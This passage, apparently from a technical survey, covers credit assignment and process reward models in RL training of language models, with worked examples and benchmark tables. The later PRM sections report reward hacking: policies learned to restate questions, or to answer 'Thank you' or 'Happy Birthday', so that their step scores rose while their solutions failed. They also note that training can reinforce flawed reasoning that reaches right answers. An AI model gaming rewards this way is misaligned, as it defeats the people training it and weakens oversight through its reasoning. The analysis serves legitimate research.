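For a 23,000-token response, VinePPO would need 31 million tokens of extra text to estimate values for 300 prefixes. Estimating values for only 10 prefixes reduces this to about 1.1 million tokens. That is still 50 times the length of the response, so some later methods also try to get more use out of each sample, and some researchers have gone back to the critic and tried to fix it.

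### Sampling at fewer points

In Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), the method of Guo and colleagues, a segment can be any run of tokens, not only a line or a sentence, so its boundaries can go where the value has probably changed. If the policy gave every token in a stretch a probability close to 1, nearly all continuations from the start of that stretch would pass through its end. The values at the two points must then be almost equal, so sampling from both would add little information.

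SPO therefore marks a *cut point* at every token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. It then places segment boundaries to spread the cut points as evenly as possible, by minimizing the sum of the squared number of cut points in each segment. The main version puts five in each. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the model multiplied the price of a maple tree by 600, the number of pine trees, instead of 24, and the digit 6 in 600 was a cut point.

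The chain form, SPO-chain, then estimates the value of each boundary from nine continuations, as VinePPO does. It also adds a mask so that only the cut points inside a segment receive the segment's advantage.

A low probability shows that the policy was undecided, but the decision may not matter. In the running example, the filler's wording has a probability of 0.5 and is as much a cut point as step A. If both fall in one segment, the filler also receives A's credit, and some of the noise that VinePPO removed returns. The loss seems small for short segments. On GSM8K, two cut points per segment did only slightly better than five, while 100 did much worse. Boundaries based on cut points also did better than line breaks or fixed token counts, with the smallest sampling budget.

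Removing the mask lowered SPO-chain's GSM8K accuracy from 56.7% to 55.0%, while adding it to ordinary GRPO raised GRPO's accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%. Adding the mask therefore closed nearly 8 of the 11 points between GRPO and SPO-chain without any estimates of step values. Guo and colleagues ran these RhoMath experiments on a single A100 GPU.

### Training on the continuations

SPO-chain discards its continuations after counting the successes, but the tree form, SPO-tree, trains on them. The policy generates six openings of a fixed length, extends each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 responses to one problem. The value of a completed response is its reward, and the value of every earlier segment is the average of its children's values. A segment's advantage is its value minus the average value of the six segments that share its parent, including itself.

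The running example fits this shape, with A or B in the first layer, the filler in the second and the rest in the third. The value of an A opening is estimated from 36 completed responses, which gives a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.13 for nine continuations. A filler's value is estimated from only six, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Because each segment is included in its own baseline, A's expected credit shrinks by a sixth, from +0.45 to +0.375. A tree can compare A with B only if it contains both, and in 18% of trees all six openings would be the same step.

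Sharing openings between responses reduces the number of tokens generated, but the proportion saved shrinks as responses get longer. In the long-chain experiments, the first two layers were 600 tokens each. At a limit of 2,048 tokens, a full tree contains at most 208,000 tokens, compared with 442,000 for 216 separate responses. At 23,000 tokens, the saving would be about 5%, and a single advantage would cover the last 21,800 tokens of each response. Longer segments would spread the boundaries out, but each advantage would then cover thousands of tokens.

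So many responses to one problem could also make the model overfit to it. Guo and colleagues spread each problem's responses over eight training iterations, so that each iteration mixed responses to 128 problems. Some responses therefore came from an older version of the policy, and they relied on PPO's clipping to limit the effect of this mismatch.

SPO-tree was tested on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, again using one A100. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens at first and 4,096 later. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

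| Token limit during the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4K | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32K | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The lead almost disappears when the model has enough tokens to finish, so SPO-tree mostly taught it to reach the answer in fewer tokens rather than to solve more problems. The comparison is also confounded because SPO-tree used the probability mask and the GRPO run did not. Given what the mask did for GRPO on GSM8K, it may account for a good part of the lead.

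### Forks that already exist

GRPO's own responses already form a tree, because several of them usually start with the same words before they part. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, read values off this tree without generating anything extra. In their method, TEMPO, the value of a prefix is the average reward of all the responses that pass through it. The change in value is added to GRPO's usual credit:

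$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)+\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

If no response leaves the group at token $t$, the same responses pass through both prefixes, so the correction is zero. In the representative group of twenty from the first section, the opening step gets the following credit.

| Rollout | GRPO credit for first step | TEMPO credit for first step |
|---|---|---|
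| A, right answer | +1.36 | +2.31 |
| A, wrong answer | −0.73 | +0.21 |
| B, right answer | +1.36 | +1.05 |
| B, wrong answer | −0.73 | −1.05 |

TEMPO no longer penalizes A when a later mistake makes the answer wrong, but it still rewards B when the answer is right by luck. It adds deserved credit at the forks without removing the undeserved credit that GRPO assigns, so the filler keeps its credit. The added credit doubles the signal at the first step on average. With groups large enough to make the prefix values nearly exact, the noise scale of the running example would fall from 8.2 to about 3.1.

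Real groups are much smaller. Tran and colleagues sampled six responses per problem. Once two responses differ by a token, they never share a prefix again, so six responses can split at most five times. At most five tokens of any response therefore get a correction, whether it has 1,000 tokens or 20,000. Once a response is alone on its branch, the estimated value of its prefix is its own outcome. In the running example, 36% of groups of six have exactly one response that opens with A, and that response's luck then counts twice for or against A.

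The forks seem to fall in sensible places. In mathematics they clustered around words such as "let", "find" and "suppose", where a solution can branch into different approaches (although two wordings of the same approach can also diverge there). Tran and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model of 1.7 billion parameters on one H100 processor and another of 4 billion on two, with responses of at most 1,024 tokens. With their method, the larger model reached 91.0% on MATH, against 87.6% with GRPO, and 79.2% against 76.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It matched GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times faster on MATH and 1.6 times faster on MedQA.

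The size of the gain is less certain. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the lead over GRPO was 4.6 points in the main comparison on MATH, but only 0.5 to 2 points in a separate test with groups of 3 to 9 responses. The same experiments included a baseline that applied GRPO updates only to the 20% of tokens where the policy was most uncertain. It did about as well on MATH as ordinary GRPO, so restricting updates to uncertain tokens, as SPO's mask does, does not reliably help, even though it helped a lot in Guo and colleagues' setup.

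*LEAF* (2026) applies the shared-prefix idea to models that process speech. It checks for shared prefixes at a limited number of surprising tokens and ignores any prefix that only one response contains, so it doesn't treat a single outcome as a value estimate.

### Credit from a model that has seen the answer

OPPO, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, needs neither continuations nor shared prefixes. It treats each token as evidence about whether the response will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the odds of success after a token are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the token is in successful responses than in failed ones:

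$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1-V_{t+1}}=\omega_t\,\frac{V_t}{1-V_t},\qquad \omega_t=\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}.$$

In the running example, 57% of successful rollouts open with A, compared with 8% of failed ones. The ratio of these percentages before rounding is 7.4. Multiplying the odds of success by this ratio raises them from 0.54 to 4, which raises the value from 0.35 to the correct value of 0.8.

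Neither probability is observable. OPPO assumes that a model with the correct answer added to its prompt generates text as the policy does when it succeeds, and that the ordinary model, without the answer, generates text as the policy does when it fails. Computing the ratio then takes one extra forward pass over the finished response. Either the policy or a larger frozen model can do this scoring.

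The assumption about failure is wrong because the ordinary model's responses include successes. Even if the assumption about success held perfectly, the ratio for A would be 0.57/0.25, or 2.3, and the estimated value after A would be 0.55. A's credit would be +0.20 instead of the true +0.45, and B's would be −0.11 instead of −0.15. The credits would have the right signs but the wrong sizes, and they would no longer average to zero. Li and colleagues note that the approximation is worst when the value is near one half, which is also where the method assigns the most credit.

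The assumption about success is harder to check. A model that has seen the answer may favour words that repeat it over steps that lead to it. To prevent this, OPPO keeps only the size of each token's credit and takes the sign from the outcome of the whole response relative to its group. The full method reached 49.5% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 46.4% for GRPO and 43.0% for OPPO without this safeguard.

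But the guard gives up one of VinePPO's main benefits. If a rollout opens with A and then fails, OPPO penalizes A more heavily than the filler. This could be a serious problem on hard questions. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 5% to 30%. It still fails 70% of the time, so with a credit of size 0.25 it would receive 0.25 × (0.3 − 0.7) = −0.10 on average, whereas plain outcome credit would be positive on average. OPPO then subtracts the group's average token credit. That average is negative on a hard problem, so subtracting it raises the step's credit, but only slightly if most tokens hardly matter, because the average will then be close to zero.

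In practice the method still beat its baselines. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two H200 processors with groups of eight. It reached 76.0% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. With a 32-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 51.3%, though some of that gain may be knowledge transferred from the larger model. The lead over GRPO was 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and 10.8 points for those over 1,024, which is encouraging for long chains. However, the total credit also deviated more from $R-V_0$ as responses got longer, especially in failed ones. None of the baselines used sampled step values, so these results don't show how OPPO compares with VinePPO or SPO.

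*IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) takes a related shortcut. It makes the model answer immediately after each prefix and rewards tokens that reduce the model's uncertainty about the answer. The method is meant to shorten reasoning, and it cut length by up to 47%. Reduced uncertainty is an imperfect measure of a step's value, because a step that convinces the model of a wrong answer also reduces uncertainty.

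### Why PPO's critic failed on long chains

A good critic would make all this sampling unnecessary, since it could value every token in one pass. Researchers at ByteDance argued that critics had failed on long chains for reasons that were fixable. One of these concerns generalized advantage estimation, PPO's fading sum of present and later surprises. The same sum usually supplies the critic's training target. If $m$ tokens remain, counting the current one, the target for its prefix can be rewritten as

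$$\hat A_t+V_\phi(s_t)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{m-1}\lambda^{l-1}V_\phi(s_{t+l})+\lambda^{m-1}R.$$

This is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the actual reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, most of the weight falls on predictions for the next 20 tokens or so. A thousand tokens from the end, the reward's weight is less than $10^{-22}$.

Suppose the critic in the running example starts by predicting 0.35 everywhere, and a 1,000-token rollout opens with A and succeeds. The target just after A is still almost exactly 0.35, so the critic's prediction there barely changes, and only its predictions near the end improve. Further training can extend the improvement back a few dozen tokens at a time, while the policy keeps changing. At $\lambda=1$ the target at every prefix is the reward, so averaging over rollouts would bring the critic's prediction after A to 0.8. These targets are noisier,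 but they don't depend on the critic's errors.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found another problem with the critic's starting point. Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and gives lower scores to unfinished ones. The critic's predictions therefore rise as the response gets longer, so each token seems to improve the response. Because a token's advantage also includes later prediction errors, the earliest tokens get the most undeserved credit. In their experiments, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too.

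VC-PPO makes two changes to PPO. It first trains the critic on outcomes from a frozen policy, so that the critic's predictions fit those outcomes before the policy starts to change. It then uses $\lambda=1$ for the critic's targets but keeps a lower $\lambda$, such as 0.95, for the policy's advantages. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and an 8K token limit, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a 16K limit, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. VC-PPO and GRPO scored about the same on science questions and programming contests.

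Yuan and colleagues also argue that using separate settings adds no bias to the policy gradient, whatever the critic predicts, but their derivation shows this only for the baseline $V_\phi(s_t)$. The policy's advantage also contains the critic's predictions for later prefixes, and errors in those predictions bias the gradient when $\lambda$ is below 1.

Their most informative test varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. AIME accuracy was 41.3% at 0.95 and 41.9% at 0.99, but only 29.4% at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. This strongly suggests that the critic could distinguish good prefixes from bad ones within a response. If it had only learned which problems were easy, a lower $\lambda$ should have hurt accuracy, because tokens far from the end would have received almost no credit. The critic that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined mostly could not make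 this distinction, so the failure they found probably depends on how the critic was trained.

### VAPO

The ByteDance team went further in *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which lets the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

A response of 400 tokens gets $\lambda=0.95$ and one of 10,000 gets 0.998, so a surprise reaches back about 20 tokens in the first and about 500 in the second. The reach is always about 5% of the response, so the final surprise has a weight of only about $e^{-20}$, or two billionths, at the first token, however long the response is. Credit for early steps therefore depends almost entirely on the critic.

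VAPO kept both VC-PPO changes and added four that have little to do with the critic: a higher upper clipping limit, equal weight for every token in the batch, an extra loss that imitates correct responses, and 16 samples per problem instead of one. It scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses no critic and was trained from the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Three VAPO runs all peaked between 60% and 61%.

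| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without critic pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate λ settings | 33% |
| VAPO with a fixed policy λ | 45% |
| VAPO without the higher clipping limit | 46% |
| VAPO without the imitation loss | 54% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

The critic clearly needed the repairs, but it is uncertain how much it contributed to VAPO's lead over DAPO. DAPO already had the higher clipping limit, equal token weights and repeated samples, but not the imitation loss. Without that loss, VAPO led by 4 points, or about one problem on a 30-problem test.

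The result also took a lot of data. Each batch held 8,192 responses, and 5,000 updates on 512 responses each would use about 2.6 million responses if none were reused. VinePPO needs extra generation, while VAPO needs a second large network trained on enough outcomes to become reliable. The rule for $\lambda$ is also a heuristic, and *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists finding a theoretically optimal version as an open problem. Few groups have pursued this line of work. In their survey, Yang and colleagues found that research on language models still strongly favours methods without critics.

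### Steps that cannot be replayed

Even for plain text, a program can return a model to an earlier prefix only approximately. As a model writes, it caches intermediate results for each token. When the program feeds the text back in, the model recomputes those results in one large block, usually alongside different requests. This can introduce small numerical differences that change the next token.

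In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured how much this affects token credit. The first pass sampled continuations while the original cache was still in memory. The second repeated the same requests with the cache still in place, which gave the noise floor, called *replica noise*. The final pass cleared the cache and fed the text back in. Of 636 positions where at least one pass gave non-zero credit, 77 had credit only after re-feeding, and 18 had it only in the repeat. The re-feeding figure includes the effect of processing requests in different batches, as real training systems do.

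Rounding differences are probably a minor problem for VinePPO. There is no obvious reason they would favour right answers, so they should mostly add noise to estimates that are already noisy. They matter more for claims that one particular token caused a success.

Branching from an intermediate step is harder for agents, because restoring the text does not restore a changed file or a live website. Some agent methods avoid branching by using implicit step rewards. Zhang shows that if a program restores the full state, tries two actions from it and continues under the same conditions, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect of choosing one action over the other. Without restoring the state, it can be impossible to determine even whether that effect is positive or negative.

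Zhang's proof uses a small example in which a hidden variable $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The recorded text is always the same, the action always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1. For instance, a website might serve one of two page layouts, and an agent might click the button that suits the layout it sees, but the training log omits the layout. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log.

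| Hidden state | Action taken | Reward received | Reward for the other action, world 1 | Reward for the other action, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Z = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world 1, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time, so choosing 1 over 0 is worth +1/2 on average. In world 2, the roles are reversed, so the same choice is worth −1/2. The last two columns never appear in the log, so collecting more logs would not help.

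The example requires the action to depend on something the log omits. If the agent chose its button at random, independently of the layout, action 0 would sometimes fail in world 1 and action 1 in world 2, and the log would soon be enough to distinguish the two worlds. A language model solving a mathematics problem is close to this better case, because it samples each token from probabilities that depend on the visible text. For an agent, the problem arises when the credit method has less information than the policy had.

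## Process reward models trained on step labels

The methods described so far estimate the value of each step repeatedly while the policy trains. With a process reward model (PRM), most of that work happens earlier. Developers collect solutions, label the steps and train a network to predict the labels. The network can then score every step of a new solution in one pass, without sampling continuations. The meaning of the scores depends on what the labels record, which differs considerably between PRMs.

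### Three meanings of a step score

The most direct option is to label steps as correct or incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people do this for an OpenAI model's solutions to MATH problems. Labelers marked a step negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, neutral if correct and easy to verify, and positive if it also moved the solution forward. The labels therefore held some information about progress, but the PRM ranked solutions best when the researchers treated neutral steps as positive, which left only the distinction between correct and incorrect.

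*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) replaced the human judges with sampled continuations. A step gets a good label if a model can reach the right answer from it, so the score measures how likely success is from that point on, which is the value of the prefix ending with that step.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argued in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should be its advantage, meaning how much the step changed the likelihood of success.

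These scores can disagree sharply. The arithmetic slip considered earlier lowers the chance of success only from 80% to 76%. The filler in the running example is true but useless. A flawed argument can also work. If the policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, it gets the right answer, 1/4, and its chance of success might rise from 35% to 95%.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in that chance |
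|---|---|---|---|
| Slip that the policy usually corrects | No | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Filler after A | Yes | 0.80 | 0 |
| Filler after B | Yes | 0.20 | 0 |
| Crossing out the sixes | No | 0.95 | +0.60 |

The same filler scores 0.80 or 0.20 in the third column, depending on the step before it. The last column removes this distortion but gives an invalid step the highest score in the table.

### Soundness and contribution to the answer

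Better sampling would not change the result for the crossed-out sixes. Even with unlimited continuations, an outcome-based score measures how a step contributes to the final answer, whether or not the step is sound. The same is true of VinePPO's advantages and plain outcome rewards. In mathematics, bad steps usually make a right answer less likely, so training on outcomes discourages most of them. But if a bad step reliably leads to the right answer, training makes it more common.

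Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a model may learn to exploit an outcome that is only a proxy for good behaviour. That argument depends on labels that mark whether each step is correct. A PRM trained on sampled labels also scores every step but doesn't offer the same protection, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to oversee a model by reading its reasoning.

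Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should not be based on whether each step is correct. A policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, they say, and penalizing these steps could stop it from finding the answer. This position is reasonable if the aim is accuracy on problems with checkable answers, but much less attractive if someone intends to rely on the argument itself, as with a proof or a medical recommendation.

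Human labels have limits too, since they reward whatever convinces the labeller. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who matched the researchers' judgments at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. Formal tools may be stricter where they apply. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes FOVER, which uses the theorem provers Z3 and Isabelle to label erroneous steps without human help.

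### What human labels achieved

The OpenAI dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers stopped at the first wrong step, so any later steps in a flawed solution are unlabelled. The researchers mostly chose solutions that had a wrong answer but scored highly under the latest version of the PRM. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions by a similar rule was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

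They then used the PRM to choose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, ranking each solution by the product of the probabilities that its steps were correct. The chosen solutions were right for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. An outcome reward model (ORM) did only slightly better than a majority vote over the answers, and the PRM's lead over both widened as the number of candidates grew. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates per question, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

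The PRM and the ORM had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions, using the large PRM to label them. Models trained on step labels beat those trained on whole-solution labels at every data size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels from checking only the final answer. The researchers attributed this to solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning, which the PRM can reject but an answer checker accepts. These experiments only tested how well a reward model picks from finished solutions, and the researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote them.

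### How sampling produces labels

To label a step, Math-Shepherd has a model called the *completer* finish the solution $N$ times from the end of that step. If $a_j$ is the answer from continuation $j$ and $a^*$ is the known right answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

$$y^{\text{hard}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j=a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad y^{\text{soft}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*].$$

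The soft label is the same estimate VinePPO uses, except that the completer need not be the policy being trained. Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step on about 440,000 solutions. They trained their PRM on hard labels because these work with an ordinary language-model training program.

A hard label records whether success is possible, which is a much weaker condition than whether it is likely. If the chance of success after a step is $V$, the step gets a 0 with probability $(1-V)^N$. In the running example with $N=8$, step A almost always gets a 1, but step B also gets a 1 83% of the time, and the arithmetic slip almost always does. On a hard problem the error goes the other way. A good step that leaves the completer with a 2% chance of success gets a 0 in 85% of cases.

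With more continuations, the good step would be labelled correct, but so would even more bad ones. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels agreed with the human labels 86% of the time at $N=4$, and agreement fell as $N$ grew further. Soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels as $N$ grew, but PRMs trained on either type performed about equally well.

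*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied labeling errors on 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Four completers made eight attempts from each step. When a completer rarely solved a problem, it tended to fail even from sound steps, so the labels placed the first error too early. The labels placed it too late when the completer repaired the first mistake and failed only after further mistakes. For the stronger Qwen completer, these late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved. Replacing a weak completer with a strong one can therefore reduce early labels but increase late ones.

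Sampling also takes a lot of compute. Eight continuations from each step of a ten-step solution make 80 samples. If the PRM needs only the position of the first error, a binary search can find it by testing about four prefixes, which takes 32 samples. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) credits this idea to an earlier method, OmegaPRM. The implicit process reward model avoids step sampling.

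Ding and colleagues reduced the computation to 6% of the usual amount with a 1.5-billion-parameter completer. They sampled continuations only for solutions with wrong answers, and only on problems that the completer solved often enough. Near the first detected error, they divided each soft label by the completer's overall success rate on the problem and capped the result at 1. In the running example, this would raise the label after B from 0.20 to 0.20/0.35, or 0.57, and the label after A to 1. They added solutions with right answers to the training data with every step marked correct. Such solutions contained few errors on problems that the completer usually solved, but this rule would label the crossed-out sixes correct without any check.

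### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, measured how much the choice of label matters in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained separate PRMs on labels from sampling, from a 72-billion-parameter model acting as a judge, and from the human annotators of PRM800K. In one test, each PRM picked the best of eight solutions, and the researchers checked the final answer of the one it picked. The other test was ProcessBench, the benchmark of human-marked solutions that Ding and colleagues also used, in which a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on solutions without them.

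| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampling, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

PRMs trained on the Qwen team's sampled labels were the best at picking right answers but much worse than those trained on human labels at finding errors. The second and third rows use the same solutions, so differences in the solutions can't explain why the judge's labels did better on ProcessBench. The gap was largest on hard problems. On olympiad questions, the PRM trained on sampled labels located the first error in 12.7% of flawed solutions and passed only 41.3% of sound ones. With the judge's labels, these figures were 24.7% and 97.1%.

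The best-of-8 test hides this weakness because it accepts any solution with a right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models do reach right answers through flawed steps and that PRMs often fail to detect the flaws. They also found that existing PRMs often gave their lowest score to the step that stated the final answer, a sign that the PRMs had shifted towards judging outcomes. When they kept only solutions where sampling and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data remained. A PRM trained on this smaller set performed as well on ProcessBench as the judge-trained one.

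More recent results also suggest that a PRM can be useful for choosing answers without being very good at checking arguments. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) compared ten PRMs at picking the best of eight solutions, and all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. The published Math-Shepherd model and a model trained on PRM800K tied at 60.4%, but *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) reports that they score 31.5 and 56.5 respectively on ProcessBench.

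Outcome labels can still teach a model something about whether steps are sound. Sun and colleagues marked every step as right or wrong according to the solution's final answer, and gave their model a third option for doubtful steps so that it could partly ignore the bad labels. It scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging whether a solution succeeds. Rewarding only the final verdict also improved the verifier's checking of individual steps. The paper's explanation assumes that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which is not true in the case of the crossed-out sixes.

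### Measuring progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues use progress scores to supplement the outcome reward. The credit for a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q^{\pi}$ is the expected outcome if the policy continues after the step, $\alpha$ is a weight, and $A^{\mu}$ is the change in the success rate of a separate *prover* policy $\mu$. A network called a process advantage verifier learns to predict this change from the prover's continuations.

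The prover has to differ from the policy. $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's own advantage plus the value of the prefix, which only acts as a baseline. If the prover were the policy itself, the credit would reduce to $(1+\alpha)A^{\pi}$, which trains the policy in the same direction as the outcome reward alone. VinePPO uses the policy's own advantages to reduce noise, whereas Setlur and colleagues want to change the direction of the update.

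Each step gets credit only for how much it changes the prover's chance of success. If it also got credit for the changes later steps cause, the total would again be outcome-only credit with a different baseline.

A useful prover must distinguish the policy's good steps from its bad ones. One simple way to build one is to give the policy $K$ attempts and count a success if any is right, which turns a success rate of $V$ into $1-(1-V)^K$. In a harder version of the running example, A leads to the right answer 8% of the time and B only 2%.

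| Attempts by the prover | Success after A | Success after B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

A very weak prover fails after either step, and a very strong one succeeds after either. The best strength depends on the problem. In the original example, where the success rates are 80% and 20%, allowing four attempts shrinks the difference from 0.60 to 0.41. For an idealized update, Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps, and it shrinks if the steps that are good for the prover differ from those that are good for the policy. A prover weaker than the policy can therefore still help improve it.

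The experiments used Google's Gemma models on MATH. In reinforcement learning, adding progress scores raised accuracy by more than 6% over outcome rewards alone and needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples. That sample count excludes the continuations used to train the verifier. A 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both the 2-billion and the 9-billion-parameter policy, even though both policies overtook it within a few updates. The trained policies also solved some problems that the starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

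When the reward was a strong prover's success rate after each step, rather than the change in that rate, the policy learned to restate the question and never solve it. Restating the question is correct but useless, yet it earns a high score every time because a strong prover can still solve the problem afterward.

### Training a policy against step scores

Wang and colleagues had already trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with PPO in 2023, using a PRM to reward each step. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. When they used the PRM to choose among the trained model's solutions on MATH, accuracy was 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. They suspected that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

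Training also pushes the policy toward steps that the PRM scores too highly. This is *reward hacking*, in which the measured reward rises while the solutions get no better or even get worse. DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it developed R1. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argued in *Stop Summation* that much of the trouble comes from the standard reinforcement learning practice of crediting each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these rewards instead.

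Suppose a solution has three steps. The first states a plan, the second makes a calculation error, and the third draws a valid conclusion from the wrong number. The PRM gives these steps +0.8, −0.4 and +0.6. Before any baseline is subtracted, the credits are as follows.

| Step | PRM score | Credit by summing | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce a plan | +0.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |
| Wrong calculation | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
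| Valid conclusion from the wrong number | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |

Summing the step scores rewards the mistake because a well-scored step follows it. It also rewards padding, since each extra sentence of planning adds another 0.8. A response with ten such sentences and no calculation would score 8. Under PURE, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score, and later steps receive zero, so more planning adds nothing.

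In practice, PURE multiplies each score by a weight and leaves the rest of the training program as it was:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i.$$

At $T=0.1$, the setting Cheng and colleagues used, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. Summing the new rewards in the example gives the credits in the last column to within 0.0001.

Summing step scores is harmful for only some kinds of score. Exact progress scores add up to the outcome minus the starting value, however many steps there are, so a policy can't increase the total by adding filler. But the sum of correctness scores can grow with the number of steps.

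Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the 39.5% that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored before this training. When they used the minimum score instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates and matched the accuracy of training on checked answers in about 30% as many updates. A mixed version used PRM scores on every problem and also checked the final answers on a tenth of them.

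| Average accuracy on five benchmarks | Before training | Checked answers only | PRM with minimum | PRM plus 10% checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The largest gain in the table is the mixed version's 5-point lead over checked answers on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Almost all of it comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the mixed version scored 82.5% against 60.0%. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks is 0.6 points. With the other two models, its lead on those four benchmarks is about 3.5 points, which is better evidence that mixing the rewards helps.

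The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out what happened later. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking. In the run Cheng and colleagues describe in most detail, the PRM's scores rose at update 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM of this type scores each step without seeing what follows, so it can't detect that the solution never arrives. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because a harmless remark on its own has a higher minimum than an honest attempt with one doubtful line.

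Checking answers prevented this kind of failure, but it did not catch repetitive responses that ended in the right answer. In a run with checked answers and doubled PRM rewards, the policy started to produce long responses of this kind, and training collapsed within five updates.

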